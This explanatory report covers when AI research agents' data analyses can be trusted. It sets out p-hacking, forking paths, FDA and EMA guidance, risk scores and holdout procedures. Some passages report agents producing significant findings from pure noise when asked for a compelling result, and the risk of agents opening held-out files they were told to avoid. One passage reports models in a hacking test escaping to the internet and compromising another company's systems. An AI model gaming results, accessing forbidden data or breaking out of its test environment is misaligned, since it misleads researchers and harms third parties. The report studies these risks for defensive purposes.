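# When AI research assistants can be used for exploratory analysis and when independent verification is required

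## What AI research assistants do, and how exploring data differs from testing a claim

An AI research assistant is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that can read files, write and run code, and revise its work over many steps. Most researchers call it an agent. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the word more strictly, to mean a model operating through a harness, which is the set of instructions, software, tools and memory that determines what the model can see and do. Given a folder of data and a question, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can write an analysis script, run it, find the errors, try again, and then draft the tables and the paper.

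In early 2026, only a minority of quantitative social scientists used coding agents regularly. In an Anthropic survey, 20% used one more than once a week, and the true share was probably lower because people interested in the subject had volunteered for the survey. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a higher figure for economists, 39%.

### One session, from request to report

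A small example shows the whole pipeline, from raw data to written conclusion. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave Codex three files from the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, a US health survey. The files held demographic data, answers to a depression questionnaire, and participants' blood levels of vitamin D. They asked it to estimate the association between vitamin D and depressive symptoms, and told it the answer they wanted, that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms.

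*The train has left the station*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, describes a routine in which an agent answers a request with a detailed plan, and the user approves it or asks for changes. Fa and Culjak put much of the plan into the request. To clean the data, the agent had to join the three files by participant ID, add up nine questionnaire items into a depression score from 0 to 27, and keep the adults who had a vitamin D reading and enough answered items. The model was a linear regression, which estimates how much the depression score changes with vitamin D among people who are alike on the model's other variables, including age, sex, income, education and body mass index. The agent also had to weight the participants according to the survey's design.

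The request left many decisions open. For example, the agent could take the logarithm of the score, sort vitamin D into bands, or exclude people on antidepressants if it could justify doing so. Each of these is an analytical choice, a decision where an analyst could defend more than one option. A specification is one complete set of these choices, which produces one estimate.

The agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (p = 0.0006). Even a difference of 50 nanomoles per litre would correspond to less than a quarter of a point on the 27-point scale. Fa and Culjak had asked the agent for a short write-up, a paragraph of caveats, a table of every choice it had made, and the code and figures. They had also told it that if the association was not negative, it should try one more defensible specification and report both.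 That instruction affects how far anyone can trust the p-value.

Real sessions can be much longer. In January 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall had Claude Code extend a 2020 paper on voting by mail to include elections up to 2024. *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* (Straus and Hall, 2026) describes how the agent downloaded the original materials, recomputed the published estimates, collected new election results and the dates when counties changed their voting rules, reran the models and wrote a new paper, all in under an hour.

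Some problems can't be detected from the data alone. Zhu imagines someone who asks an agent, "Do I sleep longer on days when I walk more?" The pattern rests on a handful of days with very few recorded steps. Only the person knows whether they were inactive on those days or just weren't wearing their watch, and an agent that doesn't ask will give a clear answer either way.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

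Exploratory analysis means looking through data for patterns and hypotheses without yet claiming that they are real. Confirmatory analysis means testing a claim on data other than those that prompted it, with both the claim and the method fixed in advance. In *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis*, Gelman (2022) quotes Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin's version of the distinction, in which confirmatory tests are planned tests of hypotheses set beforehand and exploratory tests are unplanned tests of hypotheses formed afterwards.

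The term "exploratory data analysis" goes back to the American statistician John Tukey, who published a book with that title in 1977. Tukey had earlier done influential work on multiple comparisons, the problem of running many tests at once. Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, supposes that Tukey came to find p-values too limited and turned to plotting raw data instead. In a 1980 article, excerpted in the blog post *Tukey quote I half-remembered*, Tukey called the eye looking at a picture "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated".

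Gelman rejects the opposition between exploring data and testing a claim. He argues that a graph can surprise only someone who expected something else, and that this expectation is a model, even if nobody has written it down. A graph and a significance test therefore both compare the data with what a model would have produced. This seems right about tools, since an analyst can use a regression to explore and a plot to check a prediction. But the definitions above depend on whether the analyst fixed the claim and the method before seeing the data, and that also determines how much weight a p-value deserves.

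### What a p-value means, and what twenty of them mean

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect (the null hypothesis) and the statistical model's other assumptions held. The agent's p = 0.0006 means that if vitamin D and depression were unrelated, a result at least this extreme would occur about six times in 10,000. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A significant result where there is no real effect is a false positive, and a valid test at the 0.05 level gives one in at most 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true.

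A p-value is not the probability that the claim is wrong, and a small one does not show that one thing causes another. For example, people who spend more time outdoors might have both more vitamin D and better moods. A perfectly planned test on the same kind of survey would then find the association again, even if vitamin D had no effect on mood.

The 5% also applies to one test. Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent tests, and in every case the null hypothesis is true. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

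1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, even when each test is sound. Different specifications run on one dataset overlap, so their combined risk is usually lower, but it still rises with each attempt. An analyst who knows the number of tests can correct for this. For 20 tests, requiring p below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20) brings the overall risk back to just under 5%.

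Now suppose the analyst looks at the same 20 relationships in a chart, picks out the strongest and tests only that one. This single test is in effect 20 tests, because the analyst would have tested whichever relationship chance had made the strongest. A hypothesis drawn from a dataset therefore needs to be tested on other data, such as data the analyst set aside at the start.

### The garden of forking paths

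P-hacking is trying specifications until one gives a significant result, then reporting that one. Most researchers would deny doing it. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that many of them are telling the truth but that their p-values are still unreliable.

In one example, a researcher studies how Democrats and Republicans do on a short maths test whose questions concern either health care or the military. The researcher expects Democrats to do better with health care and Republicans with the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher could suggest that men are more ideological, or if only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide who counts as a Democrat on a seven-point scale and what to do with independents. Each decision is reasonable given the data, and the researcher may run only one test.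 But with different data, equally reasonable decisions would have led to a different test, which could also have produced a false positive.

Gelman and Loken write the test result as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons. In a preregistered study, the researchers record their plan, and so fix φ, before they have y. In a fishing expedition, the researcher computes T for many versions of φ and reports the best result. In what Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths, the researcher computes only one test, but φ depends on the data, so the result is T(y; φ(y)). The 5% limit on the false-positive rate is guaranteed only when φ is fixed.

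A single analytic choice that depends on the data can nearly double the false positive rate, even if nobody wants a significant result. Gunsilius and colleagues imagine an agent that estimates the effect of a minimum wage on employment for teenagers and for adults, then reports on whichever group shows the larger response. If the wage affects neither group, and the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the chance of a significant result is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, instead of the nominal 5%.

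Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value must accept questions about the analyses they would have run on different data, even if they never ran them, because a p-value is by definition a statement about data that did not occur. They add that these forks in the analysis matter little when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. The psychology papers they criticise had small samples and noisy measures, and Gelman and Loken ask readers to treat those findings as exploratory, without calling them false.

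### What agents change

Analysts tried many models and reported one before AI, but AI has made this cheaper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents fit 100 specifications to a dataset, in ten rounds of ten, and then choose one to report. Each analysis took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per specification. A human analyst might spend a tiring week trying 100 models, and would remember having done so.

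Agents also readily choose their analyses based on the data. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four leading agents for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance. The request invited selection, so these rates may not hold for a neutral one. But agents ordinarily inspect the data before settling on a model, which is enough to undermine the guarantee of a 5% false positive rate. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this did not help because they had also chosen which tests to correct for after seeing the data. Users could avoid the problem by dictating every step in the request, but they would lose much of the flexibility that makes an agent useful.

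Readers usually don't see the discarded attempts. A reader of one of Miao and colleagues' reports would see one specification and not the other 99. Straus and Hall criticized Claude Code for keeping too few records of how it had collected its data, though they acknowledged that their prompt may not have asked clearly enough. Attempts can also be spread among people who have never met. If hundreds of researchers use agents to analyze the same popular dataset, some will find a pattern in noise even if each runs only one test, a danger that Brookings calls "collective p-hacking".

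Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposing beliefs about the question under study, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, and got opposing conclusions from the same data. Reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a typical publication. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The experts agreed with one another only modestly, so a pass was weak evidence that an analysis was sound. The larger problem is that reviewing the chosen specification cannot reveal how the agent came to choose it.

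Fa and Culjak got a similar split from the vitamin D data. They asked a second agent to find no association and steered it towards a simpler model without survey weights. It found none (p = 0.855). Its margin of error was wide enough to include the first agent's estimate, so the two results conflict less than the agents' conclusions suggest. Someone who read only one of the write-ups could not know this.

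A polished report can also hide simple mistakes. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found that replacing a chatbot with an agent removed almost all the loud failures, where the script does not run or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, where it runs but returns a wrong value. Most of the remaining errors are therefore silent, and the report still looks plausible.

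### Kinds of check, and two separate questions

People often use "replicated" or "verified" loosely for several different things. In the case of the vitamin D analysis:

- Reproduction is getting the same result from the same data and the same code or method, for instance by running the agent's script again on the three files.
- Recoding is writing the analysis again from the plan, without seeing the first code, and comparing the results.
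- A robustness check changes a defensible choice, such as the survey weights, and keeps the data the same; a multiverse analysis does this for many specifications at once.
- Replication is testing the same claim on new data, such as a later round of the survey.
- An audit compares the report with the execution log, the full record of the code the agent ran and its outputs, including whatever the agent dropped.

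A result can be reproducible from the original data and code but change when researchers analyze the same data differently. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, re-examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. They reproduced about 85% of the published claims. When they made other reasonable choices in analyzing the same data, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction.

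How much checking a result needs depends partly on its stakes. A result is exploratory because of how it arose, but it can also have a high-stakes use, in which an error would cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm. Fa and Culjak hold that agents' findings in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. This is a reasonable rule for what to publish as established, but it does not stop anyone from acting on a finding sooner. If an analyst exploring hospital records with an agent noticed that patients on a certain drug were dying more often, the finding would be exploratory, and the hospital would still have to decide that week whether to keep prescribing the drug.

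## Deciding how much checking a result needs

A hospital in that position has to act on a finding that nobody has confirmed. How much it should check first depends on what it plans to do, and five questions help to settle this:

1. What will someone use the result for?
2. How much of the decision rests on it?
3. What would an error cost?
4. Could anyone reverse the decision?
5. Would an error show itself in time?

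The hospital wants to know whether to keep prescribing the drug. If nurses have reported similar deaths, the agent's finding is only part of the evidence, but if nobody has noticed anything, the decision depends entirely on that finding. An error could lead the hospital to keep giving patients a harmful drug or to take away a useful one. Pausing new prescriptions for a week is easy to reverse if there is a good alternative, whereas a death is irreversible. An error might also never be noticed. If doctors give the drug mainly to sicker patients, those patients will keep dying more often whatever the drug does, so new data will seem to support the wrong explanation. The hospital therefore has good reason to pause new prescriptions and have a second analyst spend the week checking the dates, the deaths and how ill the patients were to begin with.

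Nobody can check everything this closely, because agents produce analyses faster than people can examine them. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page for Harvard researchers, advises matching an agent's autonomy to the stakes and treating the results of fully autonomous runs as leads to verify.

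### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out a detailed version of this reasoning in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft that would not be binding even in final form. It covers AI models that produce information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA recommends seven steps and illustrates the first three with hypothetical drugs.

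The first step is to define the question. Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, now wants to use an AI model to identify which participants are at low enough risk to go home safely instead.

In the second step, the sponsor describes the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and whether other evidence will also help answer the question. For Drug A, the model sorts participants by their baseline characteristics and lab values, and this sorting alone determines who goes home.

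The third step is to assess the model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of a bad outcome from a wrong decision. For Drug A, model influence is high because the decision is based only on the model, and decision consequence is high because a participant could have the reaction at home. The model risk is therefore high.

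FDA's other example is Drug B, an injectable drug in vials. An AI system inspects images of every vial to check whether it holds the right volume. The consequence of an error is again high, since a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium.

The remaining steps are to write a plan to establish the model's credibility, carry it out, report the results along with any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is good enough for this use. The plan should be proportionate to the risk. FDA may want only minimal information for some low-risk models, but for a high-risk one it may want everything on a long list that includes the model's design, training data, performance on independent test data, and code verification procedures.

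If the model falls short, the sponsor can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or develop it with more data, add controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. It can also narrow or abandon the use. Anyone working with an agent has much the same options, and narrowing the use often takes the least effort.

The FDA guidance doesn't cover drug discovery. It also doesn't cover work that only makes operations more efficient, such as drafting a submission, as long as that work doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The guidance would therefore not apply to an agent that edits the prose of a trial report, but it would seem to apply to one that analyses the trial data.

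The first three steps apply well to an agent. The fourth is harder to apply because FDA wrote much of it for purpose-built predictive models. A company that has Claude Code write a regression cannot describe Claude's training data in any detail, and the description would be little help in judging whether the regression is right. The code, the execution log and the agent's results on data with known answers would be more useful.

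### Where the rules stand now

The guidance appears never to have become final. In mid-2026, FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called it a draft. By then, the agency's chief AI officer and the commissioner who had championed AI there had both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, says in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) that it is unclear who now leads the agency's work on AI. More guidance may be coming. In July, the agency's drug centre added a document on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). Under an executive order, FDA (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence", so newer documents may use that term.

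In January 2026 FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly released ten short principles, set out in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The second is that validation and oversight should be proportionate to the context of use and the model risk. The sixth is that developers should document data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them. For an agent's analysis, that would mean keeping the execution log and a table of choices like the one Fa and Culjak requested. The eighth is to assess the complete system, including how people and the AI work together. *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that the principles are not formal guidance. They also contain no thresholds, so a company still has to decide what is proportionate.

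The FDA's device centre is considering a similar scale for medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes a discussion paper in which the centre grades devices by the consequences of relying on a wrong output and by how independently they act, from offering information to taking clinical action on their own.

### Scoring an agent's risk

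*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) also makes independence central to its framework for agents in drug development. The team, made up of an academic and employees of the drug company AstraZeneca, the chipmaker Nvidia and the clinical research company IQVIA, interviewed 18 experts in early 2026. The experts held that nobody can validate an agent by checking its outputs alone, because steps that each look correct can still add up to a misleading result. For example, an agent choosing hospitals for a trial might read the trial protocol correctly and retrieve the right enrolment history, yet rank the hospitals badly because information about their current capacity was lost between the two steps.

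The experts also thought that an agent needs more oversight the more autonomous it is, the more serious the possible consequences for patients, and the harder it is to reverse its actions or inspect its workings. They wanted several kinds of evidence instead of one benchmark, and considered detailed logs essential. Technical staff put more weight on permissions and monitoring, while clinical staff put more weight on who signs off and what evidence they base that on. The researchers chose the experts for their experience with agents, so the interviews are a guide to practitioners' views but don't establish which checks work.

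Burugupalli and colleagues turn these views into a score:

R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

A runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The reversibility and transparency multipliers range from 1 to 1.5, and the patient impact multiplier ranges from 1 to 3. A score of 5 is moderate, 10 is high, 20 is very high and anything above 35 is critical. They scored four agents, then repeated the exercise with smaller multipliers.

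| Agent's task | Score | Category | With smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking hospitals for a trial | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate | 6.1, moderate |
| Analysing disease and treatment patterns | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10 | High | 8.8, moderate |
| Explaining slow enrolment and suggesting remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | 8.0, moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | 17.6, high |

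Three of the four agents drop a category, although the lowest and highest scorers stay the same. The second agent, which is most like the ones this report covers, starts exactly on a category boundary. Burugupalli and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and suggest that each organisation set its own. A score like this can help a team rank its projects, but it is a poor reason to skip a check.

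The framework is stricter than FDA's about human review. FDA lets the manufacturer of Drug B count its batch sampling when rating the model's influence. Burugupalli and colleagues score the risk before counting any safeguards, then require evidence that the safeguards work. They reason that a reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may have no way to notice that the agent missed a file three steps earlier. Review works only if the reviewer has enough information to spot the problem and the authority and time to stop it.

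AstraZeneca funded the work, and two of the four agents are its own. Nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would give an agent the same score or whether the framework catches real failures. A 12-to-18-month evaluation at AstraZeneca and IQVIA is planned.

### What journals and Anthropic require

Journals mostly regulate disclosure and responsibility, and let authors decide how thoroughly to check their results. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added sections on AI and on authors' access to data in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors must disclose AI use when they submit a paper, should review the output carefully, and remain responsible for it. Failing to disclose can count as misconduct. The blog Journal Metrics explains that AI used for analysis belongs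 in the methods section, while help with language goes in the acknowledgments. In its annotated text, ICMJE (2026) adds that every author should be able to review the data behind the results.

According to Manusights, another blog, the journal *Science* similarly requires authors to describe AI data analysis in the methods section, along with any AI edits that change what their code does, and to give the model's name and version. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) comes closer to asking for evidence that the analysis is right. Its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) suggest that authors accompany the disclosure with indicators of robustness and reliability and with steps to make the work reproducible.

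Readers learn from such a disclosure that an agent did the analysis, but not how carefully anyone checked it. Without a disclosure, they may not even know that an agent was used. The Scientist reported on research in which most articles with suspected AI use did not disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy. The exact share is uncertain because AI use is difficult to detect.

Anthropic tells users of Claude Science, a desktop application in which Claude writes and runs analyses, to verify results before relying on them in research, publication or "downstream decisions". This instruction covers almost any serious use, but it doesn't specify how much verification is enough. The application's built-in reviewer checks claims against the record of what ran, without re-running the analysis. Anthropic does not intend the product for clinical or diagnostic use. The hospital could explore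 its records with such a tool, but it would need other grounds for changing a patient's treatment.

### When a check is worth its cost

Some of this decision is arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a result contains an error that would change the decision, d the chance that a check finds it, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. On average the check prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

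p × d × L > c

Suppose p is 0.145, d is 0.8 and the check costs $500. The break-even loss is 500 ÷ (0.145 × 0.8), or about $4,300. If a wrong answer would cost more than that, the check is worth buying.

These inputs are illustrative. The value of p comes from the error rate that evaluators found in data-analysis statements by an agent called Kosmos, and many errors of that kind would not change any decision. The values of d and c are assumptions. Changing the inputs moves the answer a long way:

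| Situation | p | d | c | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.145 | 0.8 | $500 | $4,300 |
| Consequential errors are rarer | 0.02 | 0.8 | $500 | $31,250 |
| The check misses most errors | 0.145 | 0.2 | $500 | $17,200 |
| The check costs ten times as much | 0.145 | 0.8 | $5,000 | $43,100 |
| A quick look at the data | 0.145 | 0.3 | $10 | $230 |

L should include only the loss that the check can still prevent. If an online shop sets a price wrongly, the loss is one day's sales at that price if customers complain within a day, but a year's sales if nobody would notice for a year.

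The same rule can help decide whether to buy a second check. If the first check finds nothing, the chance that an error remains falls from 14.5% to about 3.3%. A second check that is equally good, costs the same and is likely to catch different mistakes would then break even if a remaining error would cause a loss of about $19,000. It is worth less if the second checker tends to miss the same mistakes as the first, as might happen when both are copies of the same model.

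### Why the rule fails for irreversible harm

Averages are a sensible guide for someone who makes many similar decisions and can absorb the occasional loss. But a trial participant who receives ten times the intended dose is no better off because the other participants were fine. The person who saves the $500 is also rarely the person who gets hurt. In such cases, L is also a guess. Someone who puts the harm at $1 million will buy far fewer checks than someone who puts it at $100 million, and may learn which figure was more reasonable only after the harm has happened.

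The rule also doesn't show whether a result is safe to use after a check, only whether the check is worth doing. In the starting example, about one in 30 results that pass the check is still wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for an advertising budget, but not for a drug dose.

When harm would be irreversible, it is safer to require certain checks before anyone acts, whatever the result of the calculation. Burugupalli and colleagues set minimums of this kind. However low an agent's score, they rate it at least "high" if its work affects who can join a trial, and at least "very high" if it affects direct patient care or safety-critical actions.

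FDA applies a minimum level of review to AI output in drug manufacturing. In an April 2026 warning letter, it told a company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026) asks how much review that means, and whether a firm could do less once a tool has proved reliable. Someone who has to approve everything may read very little of it closely, so a minimum works best when it applies to few results and specifies what the reviewer has to look at.

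Making the decision more reversible is often the better option. A trial can begin with a few participants on a low dose, and a company can release a product to a small group first. This gives people a chance to catch an error while the harm is still small.

### Five hard cases

Colleagues will discuss a chart shown at a lab meeting and perhaps change next week's plans because of it. A mistake might waste a few days, and there is a fair chance that someone in the room will spot it. Whoever presents the chart should look at the underlying data, check the number of rows and the units, and mention that an agent made it. Further checks can wait until someone wants to use the chart elsewhere.

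**Choosing which compounds to test.** Suppose an agent ranks 10,000 compounds and the lab can test the top 100. If one of those 100 doesn't work, the lab finds out after one experiment. But if the agent wrongly ranks a good compound 5,000th, the lab won't test it or discover the error. The checks should therefore concentrate on the compounds the agent rejected. The lab can add compounds it already knows are active to see whether they rank near the top, and it can test a few rejected compounds at random. FDA's draft doesn't cover drug discovery, which is reasonable as long as experiments follow. The draft would become relevant if the company later used the same ranking as evidence of safety.

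**A dashboard figure that reaches a board.** An analyst has an agent build a weekly chart of how many customers each regional office loses. Managers glance at it for months. Then someone copies one figure into a presentation, and the board uses it to decide whether to close an office. Nobody decided that this figure was important enough to check. If closing the wrong office would cost $2 million, the $500 check is worth its price even if the chance of a consequential error is only 0.03%. The person preparing the presentation is best placed to request the check, because the analyst may not know that the board will see the figure.

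In a dose-setting analysis, an agent helps to choose the dose that trial participants will receive. An error in converting units could go unnoticed until a participant gets sick. If choosing a dose counts as safety-critical, as it surely should, an agent that plans and runs such an analysis by itself would rate as critical on Burugupalli and colleagues' scale. A second analyst should recode the analysis before the first participant gets a dose, and the trial should not rely on the model alone when animal data and cautious dose increases can also guide dosing. Regulators already have expectations for this kind of modelling. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's client note, points to an international guideline from January 2026 that covers AI models in drug development. It also warns that submitting false AI-generated data to FDA without independent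 verification may count as a material misrepresentation, even if nobody meant to mislead.

**A safety evaluation used to release an AI model.** A company tests whether its new model can help with serious cyberattacks, and an agent analyses thousands of test runs. If the agent counts crashed runs as attacks that the model failed to carry out, the model will look safer than it is. Nobody would have a reason to recheck that result, whereas a false alarm would delay the release and prompt people to look again. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back published weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. People who don't answer to the release team should recompute the results from the raw records and read a sample of the runs that the agent scored as failures.

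Testing can also cause harm directly. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Burugupalli and colleagues cite this incident and conclude that the test environment itself needs validating.

### When someone else reuses a result

A result can become high-stakes without changing. Suppose an analyst exploring health records asks an agent roughly how many patients with a certain condition have a heart attack within a year. The agent answers 4%, and the analyst puts the figure in a slide about possible research topics. The true figure is 2%, but the agent counted some old heart attacks as new ones. At this point the mistake does almost no harm.

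Months later, another team finds the slide while planning a trial of a drug that they hope will cut heart attacks by a quarter. They want an 80% chance of detecting that effect if it is real. They need about 5,300 patients in each group if the heart attack rate is 4%, but about 10,800 if it is 2%. If the rate is 2% and they recruit only 5,300 because they relied on the slide, their chance of detecting the effect falls to about 50%, and the trial could fail even though the drug works.

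The analyst made no claim about the drug and had no reason to check the figure thoroughly. Only the second team knew how it would use the figure, so it should have asked the five questions again. The analyst could have made this easier by noting beside the figure where it came from and what it had been good enough for, such as "agent's estimate, for choosing topics, definitions unchecked". Burugupalli and colleagues similarly call for revalidation whenever an agent's intended use changes. People often copy a number without its caveats, and then the best way to find the mistake is through a link back to the code and the log.

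### Can small errors build up?

When checking is graded by stakes, most results get little of it and their errors add up, but accepting those errors can cost less than preventing them. Suppose a company produces 200 small analyses a year, each with a 14.5% chance of a consequential error that would cost $1,000. About 29 will be wrong, for a total loss of $29,000. Checking all 200 would cost $100,000 and prevent only about $23,200 of that loss, so the company is right to accept the errors if they are unrelated.

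But errors in agents' work often have a common cause. If all 200 analyses use the same data-cleaning script and the script has a 14.5% chance of being wrong, a single mistake in it could cost $200,000. One $500 check of the script prevents the same $23,200 in losses on average. So if many analyses share something, such as a script, a dataset or a standard set of instructions for the agent, a team should grade it by the total loss an error in it could cause.

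Small errors also matter more when results build on one another. If a report needs ten separate findings to be right and each has a 14.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.855^10, or about 21%. Someone who judges the stakes of each finding separately would miss this combined risk.

The objection therefore holds for grading results one at a time, but a team can deal with much of the problem by checking a random sample, as the manufacturer of Drug B does with its vials. If 14.5% of the 200 analyses are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, checking 20 at random gives a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. The errors found may reveal a shared cause, and their number gives a rough idea of how many remain. Quick checks on every result also help. By the figures above, a $10 look at the data pays for itself once a mistake would cost more than about $230.

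## Exploring data with an AI so that findings can be tested later

An agent can search a dataset as freely as its user likes if it cannot access some of the data until the search is over. A test on those data is then as good as any other planned test, though most of the effort goes into preventing earlier access.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a hospital group has records of 40,000 patients and wants to know what predicts readmission within 30 days. Before an AI agent opens any records, someone splits them into a part for exploration and a part held back for testing. The split should be by patient, so that one person's stays can't end up in both parts. A random split protects against chance patterns. Holding back the most recent year, or one hospital, is a stricter test, because a pattern then also has to hold at another time or place. Any cleaning rule that depends on the data,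 such as a cut-off for implausible blood pressures, should come from the exploratory part alone.

An instruction not to open a file won't reliably stop an agent that can list folders and run code, so the held-out records should be on a machine or account that it can't reach. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), an agent searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The researchers assembled the test data, which covered 2017 to 2025, only after the search had ended, so the agent had no test file to open. They also suggest switching off internet access, since an agent could download the missing years. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of medical tasks for agents, provides outcomes only for the training patients, and a separate offline program scores the predictions for the rest. Its rules also forbid agents to use patient identifiers as clues.

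The agent can then start work, with every attempt logged, including those that crashed or found nothing. The forecasting agent edited the model, evaluated it, logged the result, and kept or reversed the change, repeating this cycle up to a set number of times. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a fuller record that links each hypothesis to its tests, the evidence and the resulting change in belief. The researcher needs the log to know how many ideas the agent tried, and an auditor will need it later.

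During the search, the agent can try any plot, subgroup or model. P-values at this stage only help to rank ideas. The user should stay involved. The company Posit has its data-analysis agent give shorter answers and ask for more input during exploration than during coding tasks with clear goals.

Open-ended search produces many wrong leads even when data are plentiful. In *Searching for What Matters* (2026), researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon planted 351 effects in 15 artificial datasets and gave systems no hint about where to look. The best performer was their own agent, which removes each pattern it finds before looking for the next so that strong effects don't hide weak ones. It recovered 51% of the planted effects, and 47% of its claims held up when the evaluators changed the relevant variables in the hidden model. Each dataset had at least a million rows, so chance was probably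 not the main problem. Most failures came after the agent had noticed a relevant variable but still had to work out the effect's shape, its size and the conditions under which it applied.

The researcher now picks a few claims to test. Testing more claims without raising the overall risk of a false positive requires a stricter threshold for each, which lowers statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. For example, if a test has 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, testing five claims at 0.01 each to keep the overall risk to 5% lowers the power for each claim to about 59%. For every claim, the written plan should name the patients, outcome, variables, exclusions, model, expected direction and threshold. It should also include the finished script, already run on the exploratory records, so that no decisions remain.

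Finally, someone runs the script once on the held-out records and reports the result, whatever it is. If a claim fails, the agent may produce a plausible explanation, such as the effect existing only in older patients. That explanation is a new hypothesis and needs to be tested on other data.

### Do agents use what they find?

The procedure assumes that the exploration shapes the plan. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) found reason to doubt this in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*. They studied AIDE and ML-Master, two systems that build prediction models by writing and revising code, on nine tasks with tabular data. They inserted deliberately misleading exploratory results into the agents' working notes. Relying on these results should have led the agents to choose worse variables and score lower, but their scores did not change consistently. According to an AI judge that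 read the logs, AIDE acknowledged the inserted analysis in 21% of cases, and the analysis affected the choice of variables in only about 5%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both systems' standing instructions told the agents to avoid exploratory analysis, and both systems ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model. Ignoring a misleading analysis can also be the right decision. The example that Au and colleagues print describes variables such as "pdays" and "duration", which would be irrelevant to a task about wine. We can't tell from the experiment how a current agent would treat a sound analysis that it had done itself. Still, the precaution takes little effort. For each choice in the plan, the researcher can ask which logged result led to it and look that result up.

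### What a fresh test does to 100 hypotheses

Suppose an agent comes up with 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and runs one planned test of each with 80% power and a 0.05 significance threshold. On average, it finds 8 of the 10 true effects and gets 4.5 false positives (5% of the 90 false hypotheses), so about 64% of its findings are true.

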